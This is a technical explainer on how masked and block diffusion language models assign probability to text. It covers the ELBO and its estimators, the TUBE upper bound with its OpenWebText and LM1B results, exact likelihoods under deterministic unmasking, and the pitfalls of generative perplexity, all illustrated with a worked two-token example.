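# Likelihoods in diffusion language models: what is lost without a left-to-right factorisation, and what replaces it

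## How autoregressive and masked diffusion models assign probability to text

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Most large language models are autoregressive: they predict each token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens to its left, and they write by adding one token at a time to the end. A masked diffusion language model is trained to restore tokens that have been randomly hidden. It writes by starting with a row of blanks and filling them in over a number of steps, in no fixed order and often several at a time. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) dates the turning point for text diffusion to 2024, when these models began to match the quality of autoregressive ones at small scale. The main attraction of diffusion models is speed, since one run of the network can produce many tokens.

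A sequence likelihood is the probability that a model assigns to a whole text, usually reported as a logarithm. For an autoregressive model, it can be computed exactly with little computation. A masked diffusion model also has a sequence likelihood, but no computer can calculate it for texts longer than a few dozen tokens. This is a problem because many established methods use the exact value. Perplexity, the usual measure for comparing language models, is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token. Methods for training a model on human preferences, filters against adversarial prompts, and tests of whether a text was in the training data also use likelihoods. With a diffusion model, all of these have to use substitutes, which can disagree badly even on a text of two tokens.

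### The chain rule and the single forward pass

By the definition of conditional probability, the probability of two tokens together is p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁), where the bar means "given". Treat those two tokens as a unit, add a third, and the same definition supplies another factor, p(x₃ | x₁, x₂). Carrying on to the end of a text of L tokens gives the chain rule:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(last token | all earlier tokens)

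This factorisation is exact. An autoregressive model defines the probability of a text as this product of conditional probabilities and uses a network trained to output each factor. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log-likelihood of the text is the sum of its token log-probabilities, each conditioned on all the tokens to its left.

An autoregressive model needs one forward pass (one run of the network) per token to generate text, because each token depends on the ones before it. Once the text is finished, a single pass is enough to compute the probability of every token. A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all of these models, computes an output at every position in parallel, and a causal mask (unrelated to the masks of diffusion models) blocks each position from using anything to its right. The output at position five therefore depends only on tokens one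 to five, and is the distribution over token six that the chain rule needs. In a diffusion model, computing the probability of one complete path from blanks to text takes as many successive passes as there are denoising steps, typically 50 to 1,000 (Ou, Han and colleagues, 2025, *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*).

Suppose an autoregressive model assigns probability to the two-token text "AB", giving A a probability of 0.5 at the first position and B a probability of 0.8 after A. The likelihood of "AB" is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. The token log-probabilities are −0.69 and −0.22 (natural logarithms throughout), and their sum, −0.92, is the log-likelihood.

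### Masking, the denoiser and unmasking

The best-known masked diffusion model is LLaDA, which Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained from scratch with 8 billion parameters on 2.3 trillion tokens. Each training step draws a masking level t at random between 0 and 1, then replaces each token of a text with a mask symbol, independently and with probability t. The network, called the denoiser, receives the masked text and outputs a probability distribution over the vocabulary for each masked position. The loss is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the true tokens at the masked positions, divided by t.

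Masked diffusion models learn by filling in blanks, as the earlier model BERT did. BERT's training hid a fixed share of the tokens, whereas training a masked diffusion model hides anywhere from almost none to all of them, so the denoiser can work at every stage between a fully masked sequence and a finished text. The denoiser has no causal mask, so it uses context on both sides of a blank.

To generate text, the sampler starts with every position masked. At each step, it runs the denoiser, chooses which positions to reveal and draws tokens for them from the denoiser's distributions, until no masks remain. The sequence in which it reveals positions is the unmasking order. In the original mathematical formulation, this order is entirely random. Deployed models mostly use an unmasking rule instead, a deterministic procedure such as revealing the positions where the denoiser is most confident.

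A denoiser outputs a separate distribution for each blank and nothing about how the blanks depend on one another, which matters a great deal for likelihoods. *Why Mask Diffusion Does Not Work* (2025) illustrates this with a toy dataset of 100 short sequences, of which 34 begin with KR, 21 with KS, 35 with QR and 10 with QS (letters changed here to avoid confusion with the "AB" example). If the first two tokens are blank, a perfectly trained denoiser gives K a probability of 0.55 in the first position and R a probability of 0.69 in the second. Choosing the more likely token at each position produces KR, although QR is the most common opening in the data. Sampling the two tokens independently also goes wrong, producing QS about 14% of the time (0.45 × 0.31), against 10% in the data. In real text, the same fault can produce "she sell" where either "she sells" or "they sell" would have been fine,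 an example given by Kuleshov and colleagues. Revealing one token at a time avoids the problem because the next pass takes account of the token just placed.

### A sum over unmasking orders

Suppose a masked diffusion model scores "AB". With both positions masked, its denoiser gives A a probability of 0.5 at the first position and B 0.2 at the second. B's probability rises to 0.8 if A is revealed first, and A's rises to 0.7 if B is revealed first.

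Revealing the tokens from left to right gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, as before. Revealing them from right to left gives 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. If the four numbers came from a single coherent distribution over two-token texts, these products would be equal, since the chain rule holds in any order. The architecture doesn't guarantee this, but training pushes the model towards it. In *Masked Diffusion Models Are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024) show that a denoiser with unlimited capacity and perfect training would output the true conditional probabilities of the data, which agree with each other because they come from one distribution. Real denoisers fall short of that, and they have more to learn than an autoregressive network does. Drawing on earlier work, Turok, Schiff and colleagues (2026) point out in *DUEL* that a masked diffusion model has to solve every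 possible fill-in problem for a text, not only the L problems that arise from left to right.

So the probability of "AB" depends on how the sampler picks positions. For any one unmasking order, the probability of producing the text by that route has two ingredients, the chance that the sampler picks those positions in that sequence and the chance that it draws the right tokens when it gets to them:

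p(text, order) = (probability of the position choices) × (product of the token probabilities along the way)

The likelihood of the text is the sum, over every order in which its positions can be filled, of the probability of that order times the probability of the text given that order. If the sampler picks positions at random, one at a time, each of the two orders for "AB" has probability ½, and the likelihood is ½ × 0.40 + ½ × 0.14 = 0.27.

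Described this way, a masked diffusion model is an any-order autoregressive model, which predicts tokens one at a time in an order that can vary from text to text. The idea predates text diffusion by about a decade, but the connection was not obvious because diffusion papers originally described their models using a continuous time variable and a noise process. Zheng and colleagues proved that sampling with the original procedure, in the limit of ever finer time steps, is equivalent to decoding token by token in random order, so the time variable is unnecessary. In that limit two tokens almost never appear at the same instant, which is why only one-at-a-time orders count under random unmasking.

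The sum is trivial for two tokens, but a text of L tokens has L! one-at-a-time orders, which is 3,628,800 for ten tokens and about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for twenty. There are more if the sampler can also reveal several positions together ("AB" has three, including the one that reveals both tokens at once). Turok and colleagues add that every order needs its own series of forward passes, because the visible tokens differ from order to order. However, the denoiser's output depends only on which tokens are visible, so a program could run it once per visible set and reuse the result. That would still take 2ᴸ − 1 passes, about 10³⁰ for a text of 100 tokens. The exception is a sampler that follows a deterministic unmasking rule. Only one order then has any probability, so Turok and colleagues can compute the likelihood exactly.

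### The evidence lower bound

Since nobody can compute the random-order likelihood of an ordinary text, the field uses a quantity that is guaranteed not to exceed it, the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. The derivation takes one step. The likelihood under random unmasking is an average, over orders, of the probability of the text along each order. Jensen's inequality, applied to the logarithm, says that the log of an average is at least as large as the average of the logs, because the logarithm curve bends downwards. Hence

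log p(text) = log [average over orders of p(text | order)] ≥ average over orders of log p(text | order) = ELBO

For "AB" the left side is log 0.27 = −1.31. The right side is the average of log 0.40 and log 0.14, which is −1.44. Exponentiating the bound gives about 0.237, a little under the true probability of 0.27.

The two sides are equal only when every order gives the text the same probability, so the size of the gap depends on how much the probabilities differ between orders. If the right-to-left product had also been 0.40, there would have been no gap. If it had been 0.01, the likelihood would have been 0.205 and the exponentiated ELBO 0.063, less than a third of the likelihood. The ELBO alone is not enough to determine the size of the gap.

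The ELBO is guaranteed to be a lower bound only on the likelihood under random unmasking. In the example, the bound of 0.237 is below that likelihood, 0.27, but well above 0.14, the likelihood of the same text under the same network when the sampler works from right to left. This is Turok and colleagues' main criticism of the measure, since the large open models choose positions by confidence or a similar rule, and hardly anyone uses the random sampler that the ELBO describes.

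Still, it makes sense that the bound is popular, because training maximises it. The LLaDA loss described above is the negative ELBO, so anyone who has trained a masked diffusion model already has the code to evaluate the bound.

### Estimating the bound with random masks

The ELBO is still an average over L! orders, but an average of logarithms is something one can sample. Take a random order and stop it at the moment when l tokens remain masked. The masked positions are then a random set of size l, and the next position to appear is equally likely to be any of them, so the expected log-probability of that step is the mean of the log-probabilities over the l masked tokens. The ELBO adds up these means for every l from L down to 1. A Monte Carlo estimate (an average over random draws) gets by with less. It draws a single l uniformly from 1 to L, masks l tokens at random, runs the denoiser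 once and multiplies by L to stand in for the steps it skipped:

(L / l) × sum of log p(true token | visible tokens) over the l masked positions

The other form comes straight from the training loss. It draws a masking level t between 0 and 1, masks each token independently with probability t, and uses the weight 1/t:

(1 / t) × sum of log p(true token | visible tokens) over the masked positions

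Both estimators are unbiased. Even a single draw has the ELBO as its expected value, and averaging more draws only reduces the variance. Nie and colleagues report that the version with L/l has lower variance, and they use it for evaluation. To score an answer to a prompt, one leaves the prompt visible and masks only answer tokens.

Even the better version, with weight L/l, gives noisy estimates for "AB". Half of all draws have l = 2, so both tokens are hidden, the weight is 1, and the estimate is log 0.5 + log 0.2 = −2.30. A quarter of the draws hide only B, with weight 2, and give 2 × log 0.8 = −0.45. The last quarter hide only A and give 2 × log 0.7 = −0.71. The mean is −1.44, but every draw misses it by more than 0.7. Two of the three possible values are above the true log-likelihood of −1.31, which can happen because only the mean of the estimates, the ELBO, is guaranteed to be a lower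 bound.

The 1/t estimator adds further noise because the number of masked tokens varies between draws at the same t while the weight stays fixed. For "AB", one draw in three masks nothing and contributes zero. Small values of t add the most noise because 1/t is unbounded, whereas L/l never exceeds L. At t = 0.05, a draw that masks only B gives 20 × log 0.8 = −4.46, while the L/l estimator gives −0.45 for the same masked text. If t can come arbitrarily close to zero, the variance is infinite, because the chance of masking exactly one token shrinks in proportion to t while the squared weight grows as 1/t². A small lower limit on t keeps the variance finite. With a limit of 0.001, single draws for "AB" have a standard deviation of about 2.1, compared with 0.87 for the L/l estimator.

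*Improving Reasoning for Diffusion Language Models via Group Diffusion Policy Optimization* (Rojas, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured the same effect on 1,000 samples of web text. Variance peaked near t = 0 and fell to zero as the text became fully masked. Most of the total variance came from the random choice of masking level, and much less from which tokens were masked at that level. The same is true of "AB", where about 99% of the variance of the L/l estimator comes from whether l is 1 or 2.

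An obvious fix is to stop drawing the level at random. For "AB", one can evaluate l = 1 and l = 2 once each and average the results, which gives either −1.37 or −1.51, both close to the mean. Rojas and colleagues apply this idea to real texts. They found that the loss plotted against t is a smooth, rising, convex curve for one text after another, so they evaluate it at a few fixed levels and combine the results using the weights of Gaussian quadrature, a standard method for estimating the area under a smooth curve. Two or three fixed levels gave most of the improvement in error and variance, measured against a reference of 1,024 random draws. However, a few levels do not trace the curve exactly, so the method introduces a small systematic error, and the result is no longer strictly guaranteed to be a lower bound on average.

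With plain random draws, the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of draws. Rojas and colleagues cite the LLaDA work as needing up to 128 draws for a reliable estimate. Each draw is a forward pass, so estimating the bound can take 128 passes, while an autoregressive model computes the exact value in one. The noise also affects training. *Bringing Stability to Diffusion* (2025) analyses the standard training procedure and finds the estimator unbiased but potentially very noisy, because of sources of randomness that autoregressive training does not have.

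 In autoregressive training, by contrast, *Bringing Stability to Diffusion* rates the corresponding estimator as generally reliable.

The ELBO also doesn't provide token log-probabilities, even though it is a sum over positions. For "AB", the share of B is the average of log 0.8 and log 0.2, or −0.92, which corresponds to a probability of 0.40. The denoiser never gives B that probability in any context. More generally, Ou and colleagues point out that the bound holds for the sequence as a whole, and that a single token's contribution has no formal meaning as a conditional likelihood.

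### Pseudo-likelihood and one-step unmasking

Two quantities that take less compute often appear in place of the ELBO. The pseudo-likelihood is the product of each token's probability given all the other tokens. Computing it takes L passes, each with one position masked. For "AB" it is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, which is higher than the likelihood under any order.

Pseudo-likelihood counts shared information twice, because each token helps predict its neighbours and they help predict it. Suppose a model produces only "AB" and "CD", each half the time. Either token determines the other, so both texts have a pseudo-likelihood of 1, and the two values add up to 2. Pseudo-likelihood is therefore not a probability, though it may still be useful for ranking texts.

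The opposite shortcut masks the whole text and multiplies the probabilities from a single pass, which gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for "AB". This ignores all dependence between the tokens, but it is the true likelihood of the text under a sampler that reveals every position in one step. Turok and colleagues stress that such a sampler does draw the tokens within a step independently, so treating them as independent is not an approximation. The result is wrong only when it is used as the likelihood under a sampler that takes more steps.

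The ELBO includes both shortcuts. The log of the pseudo-likelihood is the average estimate at l = 1, and the log of the one-step number is the estimate at l = L. With two tokens, these are the only values of l, so the ELBO of −1.44 is exactly halfway between log 0.56 and log 0.10.

| Quantity for "AB" | Calculation | Value | Denoiser passes for L tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, left to right | 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.40 | L |
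| Likelihood, right to left | 0.2 × 0.7 | 0.14 | L |
| Likelihood, random order | mean of 0.40 and 0.14 | 0.27 | up to 2ᴸ − 1 |
| Exponentiated ELBO | square root of 0.40 × 0.14 | 0.237 | one per random draw |
| Pseudo-likelihood | 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.56 | L |
| Likelihood, both at once | 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.10 | 1 |

Four of these six values are actual likelihoods of the same text under the same trained network, yet they differ by a factor of four. A likelihood for a masked diffusion model therefore means little unless the sampler is specified.

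### What stays exact

The denoiser computes its distribution at a masked position, given the visible tokens, exactly and in one pass, without a sum over orders or a bound. If only one token is missing from a fixed text, the probability of each candidate is as exact as an autoregressive model's next-token probability, and it can also depend on the context to the right.

The probability of a one-token answer, such as "Yes", "No" or the letter of a multiple-choice option, is therefore exact if the answer is the only masked position. There is then only one order, and the L/l estimator returns the same value on every draw. If twenty more masked positions follow the answer, the sampler may fill some of those first, and the distribution at the answer position then depends on the tokens it placed there. LLaDA also starts from a number of masks that the user sets in advance, and *Why Mask Diffusion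 Does Not Work* notes that in practice the reserved length can affect what the model produces.

### Diffusion language models in use in late 2026

Kuleshov and colleagues survey current diffusion language models. Mercury, from the company Inception, was the first commercial one, and its current version is Mercury 2. They report that Mercury generates more than 1,000 tokens per second per user on standard graphics processors. Three families have open weights, so anyone can download and run them: LLaDA, Google's DiffusionGemma and NVIDIA's Nemotron diffusion models.

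| Family | Kind of noise | Block size in tokens | Parameters | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | masking | 32 | 8 to 100 billion | from scratch (the original 8-billion model) |
| DiffusionGemma | random tokens | 256 | 26 billion | Gemma 26B-A4B |
| Nemotron diffusion models | masking | 16 | 3 to 35 billion | Mistral and Nemotron models |

The LLaDA line includes LLaDA2.0, which reached 100 billion parameters in late 2025, and LLaDA2.1, from early 2026, which speeds up generation by editing tokens. The table gives block sizes because all three families use a compromise in which they generate blocks of text from left to right and apply diffusion only within each block. A model built with this structure is called a block diffusion model. Its likelihood follows the chain rule across blocks but still involves a sum over orders within each block.

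LLaDA and the Nemotron models can also correct mistakes by masking a token again after revealing it, or by overwriting it, which the any-order picture leaves out. A position may then change several times before the text is final, so a list of unmasking orders no longer covers all the ways to generate a text. Turok and colleagues exclude such samplers from their exact method for this reason.

DiffusionGemma's noise process replaces tokens with random ones from the vocabulary instead of masking them. Generation starts from a random sequence and changes tokens until the result reads like text. Any position can be revised at any step, so the likelihood is a sum over whole histories of drafts, which is no easier to compute. Uniform-noise models like this one are trained on their own ELBO, but they have no masked positions, so the exact one-blank probability has no direct counterpart. Continuous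 diffusion models turn tokens into vectors and add Gaussian noise to them. Their likelihood is an integral over noisy vectors rather than a sum, and they too are generally evaluated with a bound. According to Kuleshov and colleagues, masked models typically reach better perplexities than uniform-noise models, but uniform-noise models sample faster. The perplexities for both families are normally computed from the bounds.

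## Bounding the likelihood from both sides in block diffusion models

When a diffusion model's ELBO is worse than an autoregressive model's likelihood, the diffusion model may assign less probability to the text, or the ELBO may be far below the true log-likelihood. The ELBO alone can't show which is the case. *TUBE* (Ivanov, Kholkin and colleagues, 2026) adds a tangent upper bound on evidence, which is never below the log-likelihood under random unmasking. Random sampling gives an unbiased estimate of this bound. The true log-likelihood therefore lies between the ELBO and the upper bound.

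They test it on block diffusion models, with random unmasking inside each block. In *Block Diffusion*, Arriola, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) write the log-likelihood of such a model as a sum with one term per block, each conditioned on the true text of the earlier blocks. A text of 1,024 tokens in blocks of four therefore requires 256 separate averages, each over 4! = 24 unmasking orders, instead of one average over 1,024! orders. The ELBO is exact for blocks of one token and gets looser as the blocks grow.

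### Averaging orders before taking the logarithm

The ordinary ELBO takes the logarithm of the text's probability along one random order, then averages over orders. The multi-sample ELBO draws K orders, averages the probabilities first and takes the logarithm afterwards:

log [ (1/K) × sum of p(text | order) over the K sampled orders ]

The expected value of the average inside the brackets is the true likelihood. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of a noisy estimate is too low on average, so the result is still a lower bound. Averaging over more orders reduces the noise and therefore the shortfall. Sahoo, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Esoteric Language Models* that the bound holds for every K, tightens as K grows and converges to the exact log-likelihood.

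For the two-token text "AB", whose two orders have probabilities 0.40 and 0.14, the true log-likelihood is −1.31 and the ordinary ELBO is −1.44. With two independently drawn orders, the expected value is −1.38, which halves the gap. The ordinary estimator can use a single masking level and scale up the result, but the multi-sample version requires a complete series of denoiser passes for every sampled order, because it must compute the whole product before taking the logarithm.

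### An upper bound from a tangent line

The logarithm curve bends downwards, so any straight line that touches it at one point is above it everywhere else. The line that touches it at b gives

log a ≤ log b + (a − b) / b

for all positive a and b, with equality only when a = b. Ivanov and colleagues set a to the likelihood p(text) and b to the value of an auxiliary function, which can be any positive number that is easy to compute for the same text. The right-hand side is TUBE. For "AB" with b = 0.25, it is log 0.25 + 0.02 / 0.25 = −1.306, just above the true −1.309.

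The unknown likelihood appears on the right-hand side only as a, outside any logarithm, so replacing it with an average over sampled orders doesn't change the expected value of the expression. With a single draw and b = 0.25, the left-to-right order gives −0.79 and the right-to-left order gives −1.83, and the mean is again −1.306. The guarantee covers only the expected value, as it does for the ELBO, so an individual estimate can fall below the true value, as −1.83 does here. The variance is inversely proportional to the number of sampled orders.

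### Why other upper bounds lose their guarantee

Upper bounds on the likelihood existed before TUBE. The best known are the Rényi bounds, which raise each order's probability to a power β of at least 1, average the results, take the logarithm and divide by β. For "AB" with β = 2, this gives a valid upper bound of ½ log [(0.40² + 0.14²) / 2] = −1.21.

In practice, one has to estimate the average from sampled orders, and Jensen's inequality then biases the estimated bound downward. With two independent draws for "AB", the expected estimate is −1.32, slightly below the true value of −1.31, so it fails as an upper bound. The same bias is harmless in the multi-sample ELBO, because a lower bound remains valid when it is too low.

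In *SPG*, Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues (2025) use a Rényi bound to train diffusion models by reinforcement learning and acknowledge the bias. They also tried the inequality log x ≤ x − 1, which restores an unbiased estimate but gave a looser bound and worse results. This inequality uses the tangent to log x at b = 1. For "AB" it gives −0.73, and for a realistic text, whose probability is close to zero, it shows only that the log-likelihood is below about −1. TUBE keeps the unbiased estimate and moves the tangent point close to the likelihood. The bound in *SPG* also contains a constant that doesn't depend on the network. The constant doesn't affect the gradient, so it can be ignored in training, but a reported perplexity would have to include it.

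### Choosing the auxiliary function

The slack in TUBE is r − 1 − log r, where r is the ratio of the true likelihood to b. It grows much faster when b is too small than when b is too large. The slack is 1.4 if b is ten times too large and 6.7 if b is ten times too small.

Ivanov and colleagues tried several choices of b, and the diffusion model's own probability averaged over several orders was the best at every block size. They also tried the diffusion model's probability along a single fixed order, and the probability from an autoregressive model trained on the same data. The autoregressive model takes one forward pass, but it left a much wider gap, and fine-tuning it on samples from the diffusion model hardly helped. Even if b is right on average, a few bad underestimates can dominate the total, because every block adds its own slack.

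If b is computed from random orders, those orders must be independent of the ones used to estimate a. If the same orders were used for both, a and b would be equal, the correction term would vanish, and the formula would reduce to the multi-sample ELBO, which is a lower bound.

### Results on OpenWebText

The main experiment uses checkpoints released by Arriola and colleagues, which are small research models trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. For blocks of 4, Ivanov and colleagues evaluated all 24 orders, so the average over orders is exact. They sampled 64 orders for blocks of 8 and 128 for blocks of 16, using half of the orders in each case to estimate a and half to estimate b. The table reports perplexity, which falls as likelihood rises, so TUBE gives a lower bound and the ELBOs give upper bounds. The autoregressive baseline has a perplexity of 17.54.

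| Block size | TUBE (at least) | Multi-sample ELBO (at most) | One-sample ELBO (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.74 | 18.46 (exact) | 21.36 |
| 8 | 18.67 | 19.24 | 22.18 |
| 16 | 18.47 | 19.30 | 22.81 |

For blocks of four, the diffusion model is 3.82 perplexity points behind the baseline by the usual ELBO but only 0.92 behind by the exact figure, so about three quarters of the apparent gap was slack in the bound. Perplexity does rise between block sizes 4 and 8, because 18.67 is above 18.46. The ranges for 8 and 16 overlap, so the experiment doesn't show which is better, even though the one-sample figures keep rising with block size.

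The exact value can also be used to test the competing estimators. TVO reweights the sampled orders by their probabilities, and IS-VG-B adds a correction to the multi-sample ELBO. Both are supposed to give lower bounds on the perplexity, but their values of 18.55 and 18.76 are above the exact 18.46. The Rényi estimate with β = 2 is correctly below it, at 17.50. However, it is also below the autoregressive baseline, so it couldn't have settled the comparison with that baseline, and Ivanov and colleagues found that other choices of β and of the number of orders can push the estimate above the exact value.

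Exact evaluation may be feasible for blocks of 8, although it has been treated as intractable because there are 40,320 orders. The denoiser needs to run only once per set of visible tokens, and the probability of reaching each set can then be computed from the smaller sets that lead to it. For "AB", the sampler reaches A alone with probability ½ × 0.5 = 0.25 and B alone with probability ½ × 0.2 = 0.10. It then adds B to A with probability 0.8 or A to B with probability 0.7, so the total probability of "AB" is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 0.7 = 0.27. A block of 8 has 255 incomplete sets, so this takes fewer denoiser evaluations than the 512 needed to evaluate 64 orders of eight steps separately. A block of 16 has 65,535 incomplete sets, so sampling orders is more sensible.

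Ivanov and colleagues conclude that autoregressive models still have better likelihoods in every setting they tried. The evidence is stronger on a second dataset, the One Billion Word benchmark (LM1B), for which they trained the models themselves. The autoregressive baseline has a perplexity of 22.46, the exact perplexity for blocks of four is 26.45, and the TUBE lower bounds on perplexity for all three block sizes are above 25.5.

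Part of the remaining gap may come from training rather than the kind of model. Arriola and colleagues trained a diffusion model on LM1B with blocks of one token, which makes the likelihood exact and the model equivalent to an autoregressive one. Its perplexity was still 25.56, against 22.88 with ordinary autoregressive training. The standard diffusion procedure masks half the tokens on average and learns only from those, which makes the training signal noisier. Masking every token lowered the perplexity to 22.88.

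Newer models have also narrowed the perplexity gap with autoregressive models. *BlockGen* (June 2026), a block diffusion model, reports a validation perplexity of 17.5, against 16.7 for its autoregressive baseline. If 17.5 is an upper bound computed from the ELBO, as such figures usually are, the true perplexity could be lower. Establishing which model is better would then require a lower bound, such as TUBE, or an exact calculation.

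### Unmasking in fewer steps

The values so far are for a sampler that reveals one token at a time. Revealing several at once is faster but changes the distribution the model samples from. Ivanov and colleagues evaluated the same checkpoints with a fixed number of denoising steps per block. The table gives the lower bound on perplexity from TUBE and the upper bound from the multi-sample ELBO.

| Steps per block | Blocks of 4 | Blocks of 8 | Blocks of 16 |
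|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.78 | 221.54 | 398.63 |
| 2 | 21.55 to 27.40 | 24.32 to 32.63 | 22.50 to 38.43 |
| 4 | 19.16 to 21.63 | 20.23 to 23.25 | 19.03 to 24.75 |
| 8 | – | 19.15 to 20.67 | 18.44 to 21.14 |
| 16 | – | – | 18.22 to 19.83 |
| One token at a time | 18.46 | 18.67 to 19.24 | 18.47 to 19.30 |

With a single step, there is no order to average over, so every method gives the same exact value. That value is very poor because the denoiser has to predict the whole block without seeing any of its tokens. Adding a second step removes most of this penalty. Using four steps for a block of four tokens is still worse than revealing one token at a time, because the sampler assigns tokens to steps at random, so some steps can reveal two or more tokens and others none. If each token is equally likely to be assigned to any of the four steps, all the tokens get different steps only about 9% of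 the time.

The ranges are widest with few steps and large blocks. With two steps and blocks of 16, the floor is 22.50 and the ceiling is 38.43, so the likelihood has worsened, but by an unknown amount. The floor is also lower than the 24.32 for blocks of 8, but only because the bound is looser, so it isn't evidence of a better model.

Using fewer steps per block raises perplexity much more under deterministic unmasking rules than under random unmasking. Turok and colleagues scored the model with blocks of 16 on 1,000 held-out sequences using DUEL, their method for computing exact likelihoods under deterministic rules. Revealing the most confident positions first gave a perplexity of 22.04 at 16 steps per block, 34.74 at eight, 67.15 at four and 165.48 at two. Left-to-right unmasking had the lowest perplexity of the rules at 16 steps (21.46) and the highest at two (240.27). Under random unmasking,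 the upper bound on perplexity at two steps is 38.43.

The two sets of figures come from different text samples, but differences between texts are far too small to explain the advantage. Some of it comes from averaging, since the groupings that suit a particular block contribute most of the average. Position probably matters too, because left-to-right unmasking in two steps predicts eight neighbouring tokens at once, and neighbours depend on each other more than tokens scattered across the block do.

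### Comparing 18.46 with DUEL's 19.73

For the model with blocks of four tokens, Turok and colleagues report a DUEL perplexity of 19.73, and Ivanov and colleagues report a perplexity of 18.46. Both come from exact likelihoods with one token revealed at a time, but for different samplers. DUEL follows the one order that a confidence rule selects, while Ivanov and colleagues average over all 24 orders in each block.

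The difference between the two groups' results may partly reflect the text they used for evaluation. Both groups used the public checkpoints and report 17.54 for the autoregressive baseline, but Turok and colleagues evaluated on the full validation split, while Ivanov and colleagues used 100 batches, or roughly 1.6 million tokens. The choice of text can change the result considerably. On the first 256 sequences of the split, the same DUEL calculation gives 21.09 instead of 19.73.

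Both groups measured some of the same quantities. The ELBO for this model is 20.73 on the full split and 21.36 on the 100 batches, which suggests that the smaller sample is about 3% harder. Unmasking a whole block in one step provides another check, since the result does not depend on order. On their 256 sequences, Turok and colleagues obtained 106.10, 239.21 and 424.30 for blocks of 4, 8 and 16. Ivanov and colleagues' values are 6 to 8% lower. Evaluating the same checkpoints on different text would probably produce a fairly even offset like this.

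As a rough correction, scaling 19.73 by the ratio of the ELBOs gives about 20.3, and scaling 21.09 by the ratio of the one-step values gives about 19.4. Either way, the confidence rule would be about a point or more above 18.46 on the text Ivanov and colleagues used. Random unmasking therefore probably gives this model a better likelihood than the confidence rule, though nobody has run both on the same sequences.

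Comparing three ways of treating the orders explains this. Committing to a single random order per block gives the ELBO's 21.36 on average. The confidence rule picks a better order, but must choose positions before the true tokens are known. The average over all 24 orders benefits from whichever orders turn out to suit the text. Random unmasking doesn't necessarily write better text, though, and Turok and colleagues cite evidence that it degrades samples from large models.

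The difference in text also casts doubt on the autoregressive baseline. If the 100 batches are 3% harder, the baseline should be about 18.1 on them, yet the reported value is identical to the full-split figure. The match may be a coincidence, since Ivanov and colleagues list a running time for the baseline on the 100 batches. But a baseline of 18.1 would be above the TUBE floor of 17.74 for blocks of four, so that floor's margin of 0.20 over the reported baseline is too small to rely on. The exact value of 18.46 would still be above the baseline, as would the floors for blocks of 8 and 16.

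### Why the method needs small blocks

At a perplexity of 18.46, an average block of four tokens has a probability of about one in 100,000. A text of 1,024 tokens has a probability of about 10⁻¹²⁹⁷, far below the smallest positive number that standard floating-point formats can store. Ivanov and colleagues say that a good auxiliary function is hard to obtain for models without blocks because such probabilities are so small.

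Working with logarithms avoids the storage problem, but TUBE also depends on the ratio between the likelihood and b. Small differences between orders add up over a whole text, so two random orders can easily give log-probabilities that are many units apart. A few rare orders account for most of the average, and a sample of a hundred will usually miss them. If b is too low by 10 on the log scale, the slack is e¹⁰ − 11, or about 22,000, which is several times the magnitude of the log-likelihood, about −3,000. With small blocks, each ratio covers only a few tokens, so much less error can build up in it.

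The range widens for blocks of 16 at two steps, which suggests that the difficulty begins with blocks much shorter than a whole text. Among the open masked models, NVIDIA's Nemotron family uses blocks of 16, the upper limit of what Ivanov and colleagues tested, and LLaDA uses blocks of 32, which is above that limit.

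## Judging generated text with another model's perplexity

Sampling from a diffusion model is much easier than computing its likelihood. Researchers therefore often have the model write a batch of texts and compute their perplexity under a separate autoregressive model, the scorer. This is the generative perplexity, which for samples of n tokens is

exp [ average over samples of −(1/n) · log p(sample under the scorer) ]

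The usual scorer is GPT-2 Large, which OpenAI released in 2019. Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Generative Frontiers*, explain that small diffusion models commonly train on OpenWebText, a public replica of GPT-2's training data, so GPT-2 is a reasonable stand-in for the distribution they are meant to learn. Scoring takes one forward pass per sample and needs no probabilities from the diffusion model, so it works for samplers that revise tokens and for uniform-noise models like DiffusionGemma, which DUEL can't score. The scores are also comparable across different kinds of diffusion model, while their ELBOs are not.

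### Entropy and divergence

The logarithm of generative perplexity is a cross-entropy, and a cross-entropy is the sum of two terms. Per token,

log generative perplexity = entropy of the samples + divergence of the samples from the scorer

The entropy measures how varied the diffusion model's samples are. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero only if the diffusion model and the scorer have the same distribution. A model can lower its generative perplexity by matching the scorer's distribution more closely or by writing less varied text.

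Suppose every text in some language is a string of independently drawn weather words, with probability 0.4 for "rain", 0.3 for "wind", 0.2 for "sun" and 0.1 for "snow". The scorer and one diffusion model both match these probabilities exactly. A second diffusion model writes "rain" 97% of the time and each of the other words 1% of the time.

| Per token | Faithful model | Repetitive model |
|---|---|---|
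| Entropy of the samples | 1.28 | 0.17 |
| Divergence from the scorer | 0 | 0.77 |
| Generative perplexity | 3.60 | 2.56 |
| Held-out perplexity | 3.60 | 16.0 |

The repetitive model has the better generative perplexity because its entropy is lower by 1.11 and its divergence is higher by only 0.77. A model that writes only "rain" gets the best possible value, 2.5. The problem is worse with real scorers such as GPT-2, which condition on the earlier tokens and, after a few rounds of a loop, predict the next round with near certainty.

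Held-out perplexity, the ordinary kind, scores real text under the diffusion model. Its logarithm has the same two parts with the roles exchanged:

log held-out perplexity = entropy of the data + divergence of the data from the model

The entropy of the data is the same for every model, so only the divergence can change the ranking. The repetitive model gets 16.0 because it gives a probability of 0.01 to words that make up 60% of the language.

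A good held-out perplexity doesn't guarantee good samples. A model that writes perfectly 1% of the time and produces gibberish otherwise still gives every real text at least 1% of the correct probability. This adds at most log 100 = 4.6 to the negative log-likelihood of the whole text, which over 1,024 tokens raises the perplexity by less than half a percent. The gibberish would raise generative perplexity sharply, so there is a case for measuring both.

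### The sampling fault of 2024
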